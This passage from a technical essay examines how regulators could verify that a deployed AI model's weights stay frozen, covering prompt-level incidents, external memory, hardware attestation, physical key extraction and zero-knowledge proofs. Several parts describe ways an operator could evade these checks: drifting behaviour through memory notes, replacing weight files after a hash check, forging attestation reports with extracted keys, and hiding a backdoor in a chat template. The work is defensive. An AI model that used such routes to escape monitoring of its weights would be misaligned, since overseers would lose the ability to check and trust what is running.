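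If xAI's accounts are right, the weight hash would have stayed the same through both incidents, and a verifier checking only weights would have reported full compliance. The hash could still have been useful evidence, because outsiders had only xAI's word that the model was not at fault. Musk himself made the July explanation less clear. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler* (2025) quotes a post in which he complained of spending hours on the system prompt while "too much garbage" came in at the level of the foundation model. An unchanged hash would have ruled out new weights as the cause, but not a weakness already present in the old ones.

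A model's answers can change even when the operator changes nothing. When asked for its surname, Grok 4 searched the web, found the "MechaHitler" meme and repeated it, according to an xAI notice quoted by Willison (2025). The web had changed, and xAI responded by editing the prompts.

### Learning outside the weights

The incidents above were mistakes, but an operator could also use the rest of the system to get around a freezing rule on purpose. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) describes models that had frozen weights and an external memory. After each task, the model received feedback and wrote a short rule in plain language for that situation. It could search these rules during later tasks.

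The test used 97 simulated customer-service tasks at a bank, with four attempts at each. The baseline could search about 700 policy documents but kept nothing between attempts. Mistral Large's success rate was 1.6 times the baseline when it learned only whether it had succeeded, and 2.6 times when it also received the correct solution after a failure. With those corrections, Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 24.8% to 39.7%. Each model also did better when it read the memory the other had built.

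The researchers work for a company that makes such a memory system. The models also met the same tasks again, so some of the gain comes from remembering answers. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) argues that external memory can only provide this kind of recall. On this view, the model remains a novice with a growing pile of notes, and true learning requires changing the weights. The paper accepts that better notes can still improve performance.

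For a freezing rule, a change in the model's behavior matters more than whether the change counts as "learning". Suppose CodeBot, the imaginary coding assistant, keeps its approved weights but stores a note that users are happier when it stops refusing a certain kind of request. If it consults the note each time, its behavior has drifted from that of the version evaluators tested, much as it would have through continual learning. The operator has followed the rule's wording but defeated its purpose. Notes in plain language are easier to read, test and delete, though, than a change spread over billions of weights.

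A regulator could forbid lasting memory. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, every session starts in a fresh environment with no permanent storage, so nothing carries over from one user to the next. But this would stop an assistant from remembering a user's name or last week's project. If the regulator inspected memories instead, it would have to read what people have told their assistants. Wilf-Townsend warns that continuous monitoring of individual copies could raise serious privacy concerns.

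### What a wider manifest would cover

Besides the model's weights, adapters and tokenizer, the manifest could list the system prompt, tool definitions, filters, routing rules and chat template, a small file that arranges a conversation into the form the model expects. Liu and Tsai point to research in which attackers hid a backdoor in the chat template without changing the weights. The manifest could also include the memory software, which decides what to store and who can read it, but leave out each user's notes.

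A list of prompts and files would still miss some changes. In March and April 2026, users of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces this to three changes: a lower default for how long the model thinks, a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and a prompt instruction to keep answers short. To catch all three, the manifest would have to include the application's settings and code as well as its prompts.

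Hashing these extra items takes very little compute, since most are tiny next to the weights. The burden comes from approving every change. Anthropic made those three changes and then reversed or fixed them within seven weeks, which would have required six approvals for one product. Under a strict rule, OpenAI would have needed permission before editing its prompt on a Sunday night to rein in GPT-4o.

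A workable rule would probably require prior approval for new weights and adapters, but let operators change prompts, filters and settings immediately if they log and test each change. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, so such testing is feasible for at least one large company. A regulator could examine the log afterwards and order a reversal, but that might come too late, since the July Grok incident lasted only 16 hours.

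## How can hardware show which weights a server has loaded?

Even after approving a detailed manifest, a regulator has only the operator's word that the servers use what it lists. Hardware attestation adds a signed report from the server. The basic report identifies the software the server started with. Weights are usually loaded later, so the report gives information about them only if the operator has configured the server for that purpose.

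### One attestation from start to finish

Cloud companies usually divide a physical server into virtual machines, which behave like separate computers. A program called a hypervisor manages them, and whoever controls it can normally read or alter their memory. AMD's server processors have a feature, SEV-SNP, that turns a virtual machine into a trusted execution environment by encrypting its memory and blocking changes from outside. According to the technical primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), when software in such a machine reads its private memory, it gets either what it last wrote or an error. Intel's TDX provides much the same protection.

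Suppose a regulator wants to check one of these servers. The exchange goes as follows:

1. The server starts the virtual machine. A security processor on the AMD chip loads the first software into memory page by page and updates a running hash each time:

   new digest = SHA-384(old digest ‖ SHA-384(page) ‖ address ‖ page type ‖ permissions)

On an AMD server, the launch digest is a hash of the memory pages loaded into a virtual machine at launch, and it changes if a single byte changes or the pages are loaded in a different order. To check it, the regulator sends a nonce, a fresh random number, so that the operator cannot reply with an old report. Software inside the virtual machine creates a new key pair for an encrypted connection, hashes the public key together with the nonce, and asks the security processor for a report that includes this hash. The security processor signs a report of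 about 1 KB containing the launch digest, the requested hash, the firmware versions and whether debugging is switched on. The signing key comes from secrets that AMD fused into that particular chip. The regulator then follows a chain of certificates, in which AMD's root key signs the certificate for a processor-family key, and that key signs the certificate for the chip's key. Finally, the regulator compares the launch digest with the value it expects, checks the nonce, and confirms that the public key is the one used by its own connection.

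If everything matches and the hardware works as designed, the regulator's connection ends inside a virtual machine that started with the expected software on a genuine AMD chip. Without the public key in step 3, an operator could use a server running the expected software to produce the reports and a different server to answer questions.

The regulator also has to decide which firmware versions to accept. For *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, Li, Ma and Yan (2026) rented a cloud server that reported its status as "OutOfDate". Their strict policy rejected it, so they ran their experiments under a policy that accepted this status.

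### The GPU's separate report

The AMD or Intel report covers the main processor and the virtual machine, but not the GPUs that large models run on. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how to include the GPU, using Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100. The GPU measures its own firmware and configuration and issues a signed report. The virtual machine and the GPU also exchange keys, which tie all their later traffic to that GPU. Without this exchange, the operator could present a genuine GPU for the check and then connect a different one.

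A program inside the virtual machine can check the GPU's report on the customer's behalf. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a system that does this and starts the model-serving program only if the check succeeds. The checking program is part of the measured software, so a customer who has verified the main report can rely on its check.

So far the regulator has learned about a processor, a GPU and some software. The GPU's evidence covers its driver, firmware and settings, but it doesn't identify the model in its memory.

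### From launch to loading

The launch digest normally covers the firmware, the operating system's kernel, a small startup file system and the kernel command line, which is a list of settings passed to the kernel at boot. The AMD primer notes that the digest omits anything loaded later, including downloaded code and disks opened after boot. Model weights usually sit on one of those disks, so an operator could start the approved software, obtain a report with the expected digest and then load a retrained model.

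One remedy is to include the weights in the starting image. Li and colleagues did this with a model of 0.6 billion weights. This is awkward for a company with many large models, because each model needs its own complete image.

Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs AI models in trusted execution environments, has a more flexible method called Modelwrap. It works in three stages:

1. Modelwrap downloads a specific version of a model, arranges the files in a fixed order and writes them to a read-only disk image. It then builds a Merkle tree over the image and outputs the root hash.
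2. Tinfoil puts the root hash on the kernel command line. The launch digest covers the command line, so it now depends on the root hash too.
3. When the serving program reads the weights, a part of the Linux kernel called dm-verity checks each block against the root hash. If a block has changed, the program gets an error instead of the data.

The hardware computes the launch digest before the weights load, but the digest shows that the machine started with a particular root hash and with a kernel that rejects any block that does not match it. Under a freezing rule, the regulator would record this root hash as the reference hash. The serving program needs no changes because the kernel checks the blocks. Android phones have used the same mechanism since 2013 to detect tampering with their system software.

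Tinfoil tested Modelwrap on three models, from 549 MB to 554 GB. Building the image for the largest took 13 minutes and 25 seconds, but a company has to do this only once per version. Loading a model from a fast disk took about 80% longer with Modelwrap than without it when nothing was already in memory. Inference ran at full speed because the server doesn't read the disk once the weights are in the GPU. These are the vendor's own measurements. If tests elsewhere give similar results, the loading delay will matter mainly to operators that start and stop servers frequently.

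*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* instead includes the expected hashes in the measured software. A start-up program compares the downloaded weights, tokenizer and configuration with these hashes before the serving program loads the model. This is simpler, but it is safe only if nobody can replace a file between the comparison and the load.

### The checked bytes must be the used bytes

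Li and colleagues tested what happens when somebody replaces a file in that interval. Their server ran a small Qwen model with a private adapter inside Intel TDX, without a GPU. They compared two ways of loading the weights. In the first, the program read the weights into memory, checked their hash and built the model from those same bytes. In the second, the program made the same check but passed the file's location to the inference software, which opened the file again.

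With untouched files, the two methods gave identical answers in all 180 comparisons. When the researchers replaced the base model's weights after the check, the first method's answers stayed the same, but all 180 of the second method's answers changed because its server had checked the approved weights and then run the replacements. Both methods detected the change when the researchers replaced the file before the check.

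Using a read-only disk image also solved the problem. Both loading methods gave the same answers in all 144 comparisons, and all 24 attempts to write to the files failed. Modelwrap uses a read-only image and also checks every block as it arrives, so no later read goes unchecked.

The safer loading method had no clear effect on start-up time. It was an estimated 8% slower, but the uncertainty ranged from 10% faster to 30% slower. In normal use, the complete service took about 0.9% longer than running the model directly. Both ran inside TDX, so the 0.9% excludes the overhead of TDX itself.

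### What could still change the weights?

Modelwrap does not check the weights again after they are loaded. The hardware prevents the hypervisor and other outside software from altering them in the GPU's protected memory. Software inside the virtual machine can still write to that memory, since it put the weights there. Whether the weights stay fixed therefore depends on what the attested software can do, which someone has to determine by reading its code.

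Li and colleagues removed the interactive console and cloud-management agent from their server, which runs the model under an account with no special privileges. The server also restricts replacing the kernel, adding modules to it, and process tracing, which can let one program alter another's memory. Once a model is ready, the server rejects any attempt to load another over it, and customers have no command for switching the adapter off.

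A regulator enforcing a freezing rule would want to exclude several other things:

- training code, or any function that writes new values into the weights
- commands that load an adapter or a second model while the server is running
- routes for fetching weights from a disk or network address that the root hash does not cover
- steps that round the weights, or merge others into them, on the way to the GPU
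- remote access for staff or for AI agents doing maintenance

Irregular's maintenance agent and the self-editing model tested by Fan and colleagues could both alter weights because they had access to them.

Some of these exclusions would remove useful features. Li and colleagues cite several serving systems that keep many adapters for one base model and switch between them as requests arrive. An operator of such a system could still comply by fixing the set of adapters at launch and including them in the root hash, but adding a customer's adapter would then require a new launch digest and perhaps a new approval.

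Reading the code will not catch every bug, because the measured software includes an entire operating system kernel, GPU drivers and a large serving program. A launch digest identifies this exact software but does not show whether it has bugs. Asad, McClurg and Andrade (2026), in *C8s*, a design for running protected services across many machines, note that attackers can still exploit a bug in software running inside a trusted execution environment. Fixing such a bug changes the launch digest, so the regulator would need a quick way to approve security updates that do not change the weights.

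Repeating the attestation can show that the same protected machine is still running, but it would not reveal an edit to weights in GPU memory. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a network in which each virtual machine produces new evidence about every 72 minutes. The processor measures the boot chain, however, so editing the weights would leave its measurements unchanged.

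Rehashing the loaded weights in place would be more direct. Spoczynski and Melara give an example command that checks a running model every 30 seconds, but they list hardware attestation of the result as a future feature that depends on Intel's TDX Connect. The hashing program would also have to be protected from tampering by the operator.

### Checking weights that nobody may see

With a public model, anyone can download the files, run Modelwrap and compare the root hash with the one in the server's boot settings. If the weights are secret, the company runs Modelwrap itself and gives the regulator the root hash. The regulator calculates the expected launch digest from the root hash, the other boot settings and the starting software, then compares it with the one in the signed report. If the company loads the weights from a different image, the root hash changes and the comparison fails.

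The company can also protect its weights from the server's owner by encrypting the disk image and releasing the key only to a virtual machine that has passed attestation. In the server that Li and colleagues built, the adapter's owner and the customer each run their own check and send nothing secret until it succeeds. When the researchers tried booting a modified program that kept its old name, attestation rejected it, and neither the key nor the customer's input was sent.

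Imamura (2026) explains in *Attestable Audit* that a verifier who cannot see a file can use a matching hash to confirm only that something with that hash is running. Someone still has to show that the hash came from the files that evaluators tested.

The server's software raises the same difficulty. A verifier can calculate the launch digest itself only if it can build the software from source. Otherwise it has to accept the operator's number, and cannot tell whether the software checks the weights at all. The code that does the checking therefore has to be open, at least to the regulator. A company would probably rather show a regulator some serving code in confidence than hand over its weights.

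### Linking a test result to the weights

*Attestable Audits*, by Schnabl and colleagues, describes a way to link test results to the weights of a secret model. The model's owner encrypts the weights, the auditor encrypts the test code and questions, and both send them to a trusted execution environment. The environment runs the test and publishes a signed statement containing the result and the hashes of the weights, code and questions. The auditor never sees the weights. The owner cannot train the model to pass the test because it never sees the questions.

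When the model goes into service, a new trusted execution environment retrieves the statement from a public log, hashes the weights that the owner supplies and stops if the result differs from the hash in the statement. Each answer then comes with another signed statement that links the model's hash and test result to the question and answer. A customer could keep this as evidence in case the answer later causes harm.

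The researchers tested a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. It scored 51.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while a 16-bit version on an ordinary GPU scored 58.9%. The researchers attribute the difference to precision and to the amount of text each set-up could handle. The protected 4-bit version produced 1.84 tokens a second, and the GPU version produced 202. Protection roughly doubled the price, which was $2.61 per 100,000 tokens on ordinary processors without it. The rest of the prototype's high cost came from not using a GPU.

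Chantasantitam and colleagues avoid most of that penalty by using a GPU that supports attestation. For a test, their system puts the following values into the signed report:

h(model), h(tokenizer), h(test data), h(score), GPU report

Here h stands for a hash. The system hashes the model only after copying it into protected memory, so a later change to the copy on disk has no effect. To attest a single answer, the system includes hashes of the question and reply instead of hashes of the test data and score. It can also attest fine-tuning and quantization by including hashes of the model before and after, so a verifier can trace the model from one version to the next.

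The researchers measured the extra time on a machine that was already running in protected mode:

| Task with Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) | Without hashing and reports | With them |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU test, questions held in memory | 7.73 minutes | 7.93 minutes |
| MMLU test, questions read from disk as needed | 7.80 minutes | 8.78 minutes |
| Chat session with 50 prompts | 227 seconds | 256 seconds |
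| Single answer | 14.5 seconds | 43.3 seconds |

Hashing the 15 GB model took about 27 seconds, which explains why a single answer took three times as long while the chat session took only 13% longer. Producing the signed reports took about a second. A service could avoid most of the delay by hashing the model once and reusing the result. *KNOX* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents that use tools, hashes the model once per run and attaches the stored hash to every question and answer. This is sound only if nothing can alter the weights during the run, so it depends on the same exclusions described earlier.

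A signed test result can still mislead, because, as Imamura warns, a developer can run many audits and show only the favourable ones. A regulator should therefore specify in advance which tests and settings it wants, and insist on seeing all of those results. Imamura's design allows for auditing model weights, but the prototype only runs a security scanner on Python code.

### The running cost

Security on this scale would be hard to require if it greatly reduced a data centre's output. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) compared protected and ordinary runs on the same server, which had eight B200 GPUs. With protection on, MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion weights, lost about 1.5% of its throughput on four GPUs and about 3% on eight. Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, which develops this kind of system, so an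 independent measurement would be useful.

These results required careful configuration. On standard software, an 8-billion-weight Qwen model lost 34% to 39% of its speed in protected mode. Normally the GPU starts on the next token while the server copies the last one to the main processor, but in protected mode the GPU has to wait for the copy to finish. Moving the copying to a separate worker, together with other changes, reduced the loss to under 1% in most tests of another model on a single GPU. Using a separate worker was not yet standard in the serving programs the researchers examined.

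The slowdown also depends on answer length. On eight GPUs, MiniMax's throughput fell by 14.4% when answers were 256 tokens long and by 1.1% when they were 2,048. Most of the slowdown came from encrypting traffic between GPUs while the model processed the question, and a longer answer spreads that delay over more tokens. Power consumption did not rise.

Loading is slower because the processor has to encrypt everything it sends to the GPU. Asad and Grunseid measured transfer speeds of 3.5 to 10 GB a second in protected mode, against 51.6 GB a second without it. At those speeds, a 140 GB model would take 14 to 40 seconds to reach the GPU instead of about 3. The slower disk reads that Tinfoil measured would add to this time, although the two steps can overlap. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long attestation or starting the protected virtual machine takes.

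In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues still described the lack of multi-GPU support as a limit of this technology. The Blackwell results show that one server can now run a protected model across eight GPUs. Spreading a model over several servers remains harder because protected mode blocks direct transfers between GPUs in different machines and sends the data through the main processors instead. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much this slows a model down.

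### What large services publish

A customer of a large service usually connects to an entry point, which passes each request to one of many servers. An attestation from the entry point alone would not identify the weights loaded on the server that handles the request.

In the C8s design, an attested certificate service checks every protected machine and gives a certificate only to those that pass. The machines use these certificates to encrypt traffic among themselves, so the entry point can confirm that it is sending a question to an approved machine. In one configuration, each machine also starts only software packages whose hashes are on a signed list. An operator with the signing key could get around a freezing rule by adding a package containing a different model to the list, and every machine would accept it.

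Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests from Apple devices on Apple's own servers, is the best-known system of this kind. Schnabl and colleagues liken their design to it because outsiders can inspect the software environment. Inspectable software shows which weights a server has loaded only if the measured part includes the weights' hash, or code that checks the weights against a known hash. Without that, knowing that an Apple server runs published software would not show that its model is the same as last month's.

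Systems that run language models in trusted execution environments are usually built for privacy, and a privacy guarantee can hold whichever model is running. According to Li and colleagues, OpenPCC, a 2026 system of this kind, is mainly meant to keep prompts and answers confidential. It publishes measurements of its servers but is not designed to show that a particular adapter was loaded and used. Chantasantitam and colleagues report that AI companies are exploring protected virtual machines, and cite work on confidential inference by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs.

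Tinfoil publishes the Modelwrap program and root hashes for the weights it serves, and its customers' software can check the hashes on each request. The company said in 2026 that it had not seen any other inference provider offer this. Outsiders can download all three models in its benchmark and recalculate their hashes from the original files.

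## Whom does a verifier trust when it relies on attestation?

When a customer of Tinfoil checks a root hash, the check works only because a chip has signed the server's report. The signature is good evidence about the weights only if several other things are true:

1. The chip maker built the chip honestly and has kept its own signing keys secret.
2. The chip's firmware is current and has no flaw that an attacker can exploit.
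3. The hardware really does isolate the protected virtual machine from the rest of the server.
4. Someone competent has reviewed the software that the report identifies.
5. Nobody has tampered physically with the machine.

A customer who relies on AMD's chips no longer has to trust the cloud company's administrators. According to *AMD SEV-SNP*, the customer must instead trust AMD's factories, its storage of the root keys, the firmware on its security processor and the service that distributes its certificates. The primer describes this as trading trust in many parties for concentrated trust in one.

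Firmware flaws have already made attestation unreliable on one older generation of AMD processors. Researchers used software alone to extract the secret from which a chip derives its signing keys. Anyone with this secret could forge attestation reports for any firmware version, so requiring recent firmware would not have protected a verifier. AMD has since patched the flaw that gave the researchers access.

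The isolation inside NVIDIA's GPUs is especially hard for outsiders to judge, because NVIDIA has published few specifications and keeps most of the relevant code closed. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, had to work out how the H100's protection operates by intercepting messages between its components and reading patents. They could not establish which of two small processors inside the GPU produces its attestation reports, because an NVIDIA talk and NVIDIA's patents give different answers. A regulator who read all of the server's own software would still have to take the GPU's firmware on trust.

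### The suspect may own the machine

Chip makers developed this technology, known commercially as confidential computing, for companies that rent servers. A bank that moves its records to a rented machine worries that the host's software or staff might read them. The host usually runs the hypervisor and owns the building. AMD's design is meant to protect the customer from a host that attacks through the hypervisor, but the customer must still trust the host not to attack the chips physically.

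This trade-off is sensible for the bank, because a cloud company would gain little by breaking into one tenant's server and could lose its other tenants if anyone found out. Under a freezing rule, however, the suspect is the operator. An AI company that runs its own data centre has a motive to cheat, physical access to the machines and as much time as it likes. Its task is also easier than a spy's, because it only needs to produce a false report about its own machine rather than steal anything.

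Researchers have shown that someone with physical access to a fully updated server and less than $1,000 of equipment can extract its attestation keys, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*. With such a key, an operator could sign a report containing the approved launch digest while running a different model.

Intel and AMD responded that their products are not meant to prevent physical attacks of this kind. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) adds that the research does not change that position. AMD planned no firmware updates, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual. Both companies had excluded such attacks beforehand, but a regulator can't do the same when the operator owns the hardware.

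### Proof of where the machine is

A verifier concerned about physical attacks would want to know who has physical access to the server. An ordinary attestation report doesn't include the server's location, so a server in a guarded data centre and one in someone's garage can produce equally valid reports.

The check that ties a report to a connection has a related weakness. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which tested seven ways of linking the two. With all seven, a customer could verify a genuine server and still send data to a compromised one.

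Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, add a signature from the cloud company. Their design uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that records what a computer has started:

1. The processor produces its usual attestation report on the protected virtual machine.
2. The TPM signs its own record of the same start-up, with a key that traces back to a certificate from the cloud company.
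3. The verifier checks the two records against each other. The design binds them to one physical server, so that an operator cannot combine a report from one machine with a TPM record from another.

A stolen processor key would then not be enough, because the operator would also need a matching record from a TPM certified by the cloud company. The researchers built a prototype on Google Cloud servers with Intel TDX. AMD's SEV-SNP does not yet keep the running measurements the design requires.

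The scheme assumes that the cloud company is neutral and would lose more in reputation and revenue than it could gain by tampering. That is plausible when an AI company rents from an unrelated host, but much less so for Google's Gemini models, which run in Google's own data centres.

Intel is working on a simpler statement of ownership. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), still a draft, specifies a signed record that a machine with a particular identifier belongs to a named owner. The verifier looks for the same identifier in the attestation report. Each record has an expiry date, which Intel's software sets five years ahead by default, and the format has no built-in way to withdraw a record sooner. According to Benny_Intel, a moderator on Intel's forum, the first release of Intel's tool extracts machine identifiers, which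 is the step before signing.

The owner's identity may be the wrong thing to prove when a rule forbids changing the weights. If the AI company owns the servers, the record only confirms that the company being checked has physical control of them. The draft allows someone other than the owner to sign, such as a landlord or an inspector, but the signature would still cover only ownership, not how well anyone guards the machine.

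The Ritual engineer found that only some clouds provided a signature showing that a protected machine was theirs. Amazon and Microsoft did, although Amazon's protected machines do not encrypt memory. Google did not provide one for ordinary virtual machines protected by Intel or AMD chips, and neither did the smaller hosts in the comparison. An industry registry, also called Proof of Cloud, relies on human witnesses to confirm that a provider controls a particular processor. Its planned cryptographic checks were not yet in use.

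### Guards and revoked keys

Knowing the location is useful because of the security around the machine. The Ritual engineer describes Google's data centres as having armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of physical control. Tampering with a server there would involve several people, any of whom might leave traces or talk. But guards who work for the operator will let the operator's engineers in. Under a freezing rule, someone other than the operator has to control access to the servers, or at least be able to tell afterwards that someone has opened one.

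Key revocation helps most after a firmware flaw. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* describes a procedure called TCB Recovery, in which Intel releases corrected components, server owners install them, and verifiers can use attestation to check that they have. AMD derives each signing key from both the chip's secrets and its firmware version, so an update produces a new key that nobody can calculate from the old one. A verifier can then refuse reports signed under the old version.

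A verifier that relies on attestation also has to trust server manufacturers. Intel (2026) said in an April notice that it would update its attestation service for a potentially affected platform, but it also had to tell manufacturers to switch off a setting meant for the factory.

Revocation is much less effective against physical extraction. New firmware does not remove the weakness, which the Ritual engineer expects to last as long as the hardware. Revoking one chip's key requires someone to know that it has leaked, and an operator that extracted the key from its own server has no reason to tell anyone. A factory reset can give an Intel machine a new identifier and invalidate old ownership records, but the same operator could extract the new key.

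### Checking one vendor against another

Using several vendors can make cheating harder or easier, depending on how the verifier combines their evidence. Suppose two vendors' protections each have an independent 10% chance of being broken. The chance that an operator can cheat is 19% (1 − 0.9²) if breaking either one is enough, and 1% (0.1²) if it has to break both.

A combined report on a processor and a GPU is closer to the 19% case because the two protections are not independent. Intel (2026) offers a service that checks a protected virtual machine and its NVIDIA GPUs together. Gu and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's protection cannot work without the processor's, and that anyone who takes over the virtual machine has undermined both. SecurityWeek reports that the keys researchers extracted from processors also let them defeat NVIDIA's attestation.

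To get closer to 1%, the verifier could send the same questions to servers with different makers' chips, preferably run by different companies, and compare the answers. The Ritual engineer notes that one honest server is enough to expose a discrepancy, but also that every extra company that holds a secret is another place from which it can leak. For a closed model, that secret is the weights. Honest servers may also give slightly different answers because their chips round numbers differently, so the comparison has to account for this.

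### How much is enough?

Proof of the servers' location is the most useful safeguard for a customer. An AI company that rents its servers from an unrelated cloud provider could not easily attack the hardware without help from the provider's staff. The customer's software can reject outdated firmware automatically, but the customer cannot control the guards or practically arrange a cross-check. If the AI company owns its servers, attestation still means that secretly changing the weights file would take deliberate fraud, since somebody would have to open a server and colleagues would have to stay silent. This protection is probably enough for a customer choosing a chatbot supplier.

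A domestic regulator can go further, because it can make some of the five conditions true instead of assuming them. Its inspectors could record the identifier of every approved processor, seal the servers and accept reports only from those chips. AMD's reports normally include a chip identifier, but AMD also lets cloud companies sign reports with a type of key that leaves it out, so the regulator would have to rule that option out. Attestation would then cover the months between inspections. Revocation would deal with known firmware flaws, and penalties would deter most companies from a physical attack. A cross-check on a second vendor's hardware could be worthwhile for a few of the most dangerous models, if the operator kept control of both sets of servers.

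Most of these replies fail for a rival state, because the guards and the cloud company are subject to the government it suspects, and the chip maker may be too. The Ritual engineer points to national security letters, with which the US government demands records and bars the recipient from disclosing the demand. The government issued more than 11,000 in 2023. The engineer suggests that such an order could force a chip maker to hand over signing keys, but calls the idea speculative. There is no evidence that this has happened, but a rival state could not rule it out, and a government with those keys could produce a valid report for any machine.

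AMD, Intel and NVIDIA are all American, so the United States would have less reason to fear forged keys when checking a foreign operator. It would still face the risk of physical tampering in a building it does not control. A cross-check between each side's own chips would avoid these problems, but it would put the weights on the rival's hardware. Other proposals try to avoid needing a chip that both sides trust.

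### The December 2026 cryptography statement

Every verifier that relies on attestation needs the signatures to be sound. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had discovered mathematical flaws in some of the methods used to secure internet traffic. The flaws are in the methods themselves, so they have been there from the start. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. They plan to move their own systems to these standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than intended.

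The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. Hardware attestation and model signing both depend on public-key signatures, so it matters to a verifier how soon each can adopt the new standards.

Model signing should be easier to protect against quantum computers than attestation, because a company can update its software and sign the same manifest again, whereas attestation keys come from secrets built into the chips. In the June talk *Q-Day survival guide*, Red Hat security engineer Savage (2026) reported that AMD's and Intel's attestation keys still used ECDSA, a signature method that a large quantum computer could break. Savage concluded that companies would have to replace all current confidential computing hardware within two to four years. Software inside a protected machine could add its own post-quantum signature, but the verifier would still depend on the older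 signature to know which machine held the key.

Progress among the hardware makers is uneven:

| Component | Reported position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Intel processors | Aim of moving all products by 2029 |
| AMD processors | No public timetable for attestation in June |
| NVIDIA GPUs | No public timetable for confidential computing in June |
| TPMs | Specification updated, but reference code unfinished in June |

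Intel has since announced post-quantum cryptography (PQC) as part of its plans for TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. In August the industry group behind the TPM defined "PQC-ready" so that buyers can check the label before they buy, according to Help Net Security's *New TCG guidance gives buyers a way to test PQC-ready TPM claims* (2026).

Governments and customers are now pressing for a faster move to quantum-resistant encryption. On 2 December the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to speed up their migration and warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). The same day, eight companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not AMD, Intel or NVIDIA, backed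 faster migration in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

A regulator that buys or approves attestation hardware now should therefore ask whether its signing keys can be replaced. It should also protect the reports it receives by entering each one on arrival in a dated log with a post-quantum signature. If the reports' own signatures later become forgeable, the log would still show which reports existed before then.

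## Can a mathematical proof or a recomputation replace trusted hardware?

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of a chip maker's secret keys. The operator first commits to the approved weights, W. For an input x and an answer y, it then proves that

y = F(W, x)

where F is the calculation that the model's architecture specifies. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so a full claim also includes a random seed r, giving y = F(W, x, r). The operator must not choose r, or it could try seeds until it got an answer it liked.

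A proof system for this claim needs three properties:

- **Completeness:** an operator that computed F correctly with the committed weights can produce a proof that passes.
- **Soundness:** an operator whose answer does not follow from those weights has only a negligible chance of producing a proof that passes.
- **Zero knowledge:** the verifier learns nothing about the weights except that the claim is true.

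### Checking a multiplication without repeating it

Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying grids of numbers. A method called sumcheck lets a verifier check the result without redoing the multiplication. Take two small grids, with a semicolon marking the start of a new row:

W = [1 2; 3 4], X = [5 6; 7 8], Y = W × X = [19 22; 43 50]

The operator has committed to W and sent Y, and the verifier knows X. The check runs as follows:

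1. The verifier picks two random numbers, say 2 and 3. It uses the 2 to blend rows, taking (1 − 2) times the first row plus 2 times the second, and the 3 to blend columns in the same way. Blending both the rows and columns of Y gives 100. Blending the rows of W would give (5, 6), and blending the columns of X gives (8, 10). If Y is correct, 5 × 8 + 6 × 10 must also equal 100.
2. The verifier cannot see W, so the operator sends a formula that contains both products: g(k) = (5 + k)(8 + 2k) = 40 + 18k + 2k². It sends only the numbers 40, 18 and 2. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 100.
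3. The verifier picks another random number, say 4, and calculates g(4) = 144. This must equal (5 + 4) × (8 + 8), or 9 × 16. The verifier gets the 16 from X. The operator supplies the 9, with evidence that it matches the committed weights.

Suppose the operator had changed the 4 in W to a 5. Its output would be [19 22; 50 58], which blends to 120. The altered weights give the formula 40 + 34k + 6k², which passes step 2 because 40 + 80 = 120. But at k = 4 the formula gives 272, while the committed weights give 144. This cheat would work only if the verifier's last number were 0 or −4. Inventing a different formula would hardly help, since two different formulas of this kind agree at no more than two points.

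*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that draws these random numbers from about 2^124 possibilities. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 grids takes about 69 billion small multiplications, but steps 2 and 3 have to run only 12 times.

In a real model, each layer's input is the previous layer's output, so the verifier can't calculate the 16. The operator has to prove that number too, working backwards layer by layer to the user's prompt. The random numbers come from hashing everything the operator has sent so far, so nobody has to be online to pick them and anyone can check the proof later.

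Multiplication accounts for little of the proving work. A model also rounds numbers, normalises them and calculates exponentials, and sumcheck alone handles these steps badly. Sable's prover looks up the results of these steps in fixed tables and commits to the intermediate values, about 600 billion of them for a text of 16,384 tokens. Solberg attributes almost all of the proving work to the commitments, the lookups and the checks on these values.

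### What a proof costs

In 2024, a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. A compiler published in 2025 that converts many kinds of model into provable form took about 2,646 seconds per token on a model with 7 billion weights.

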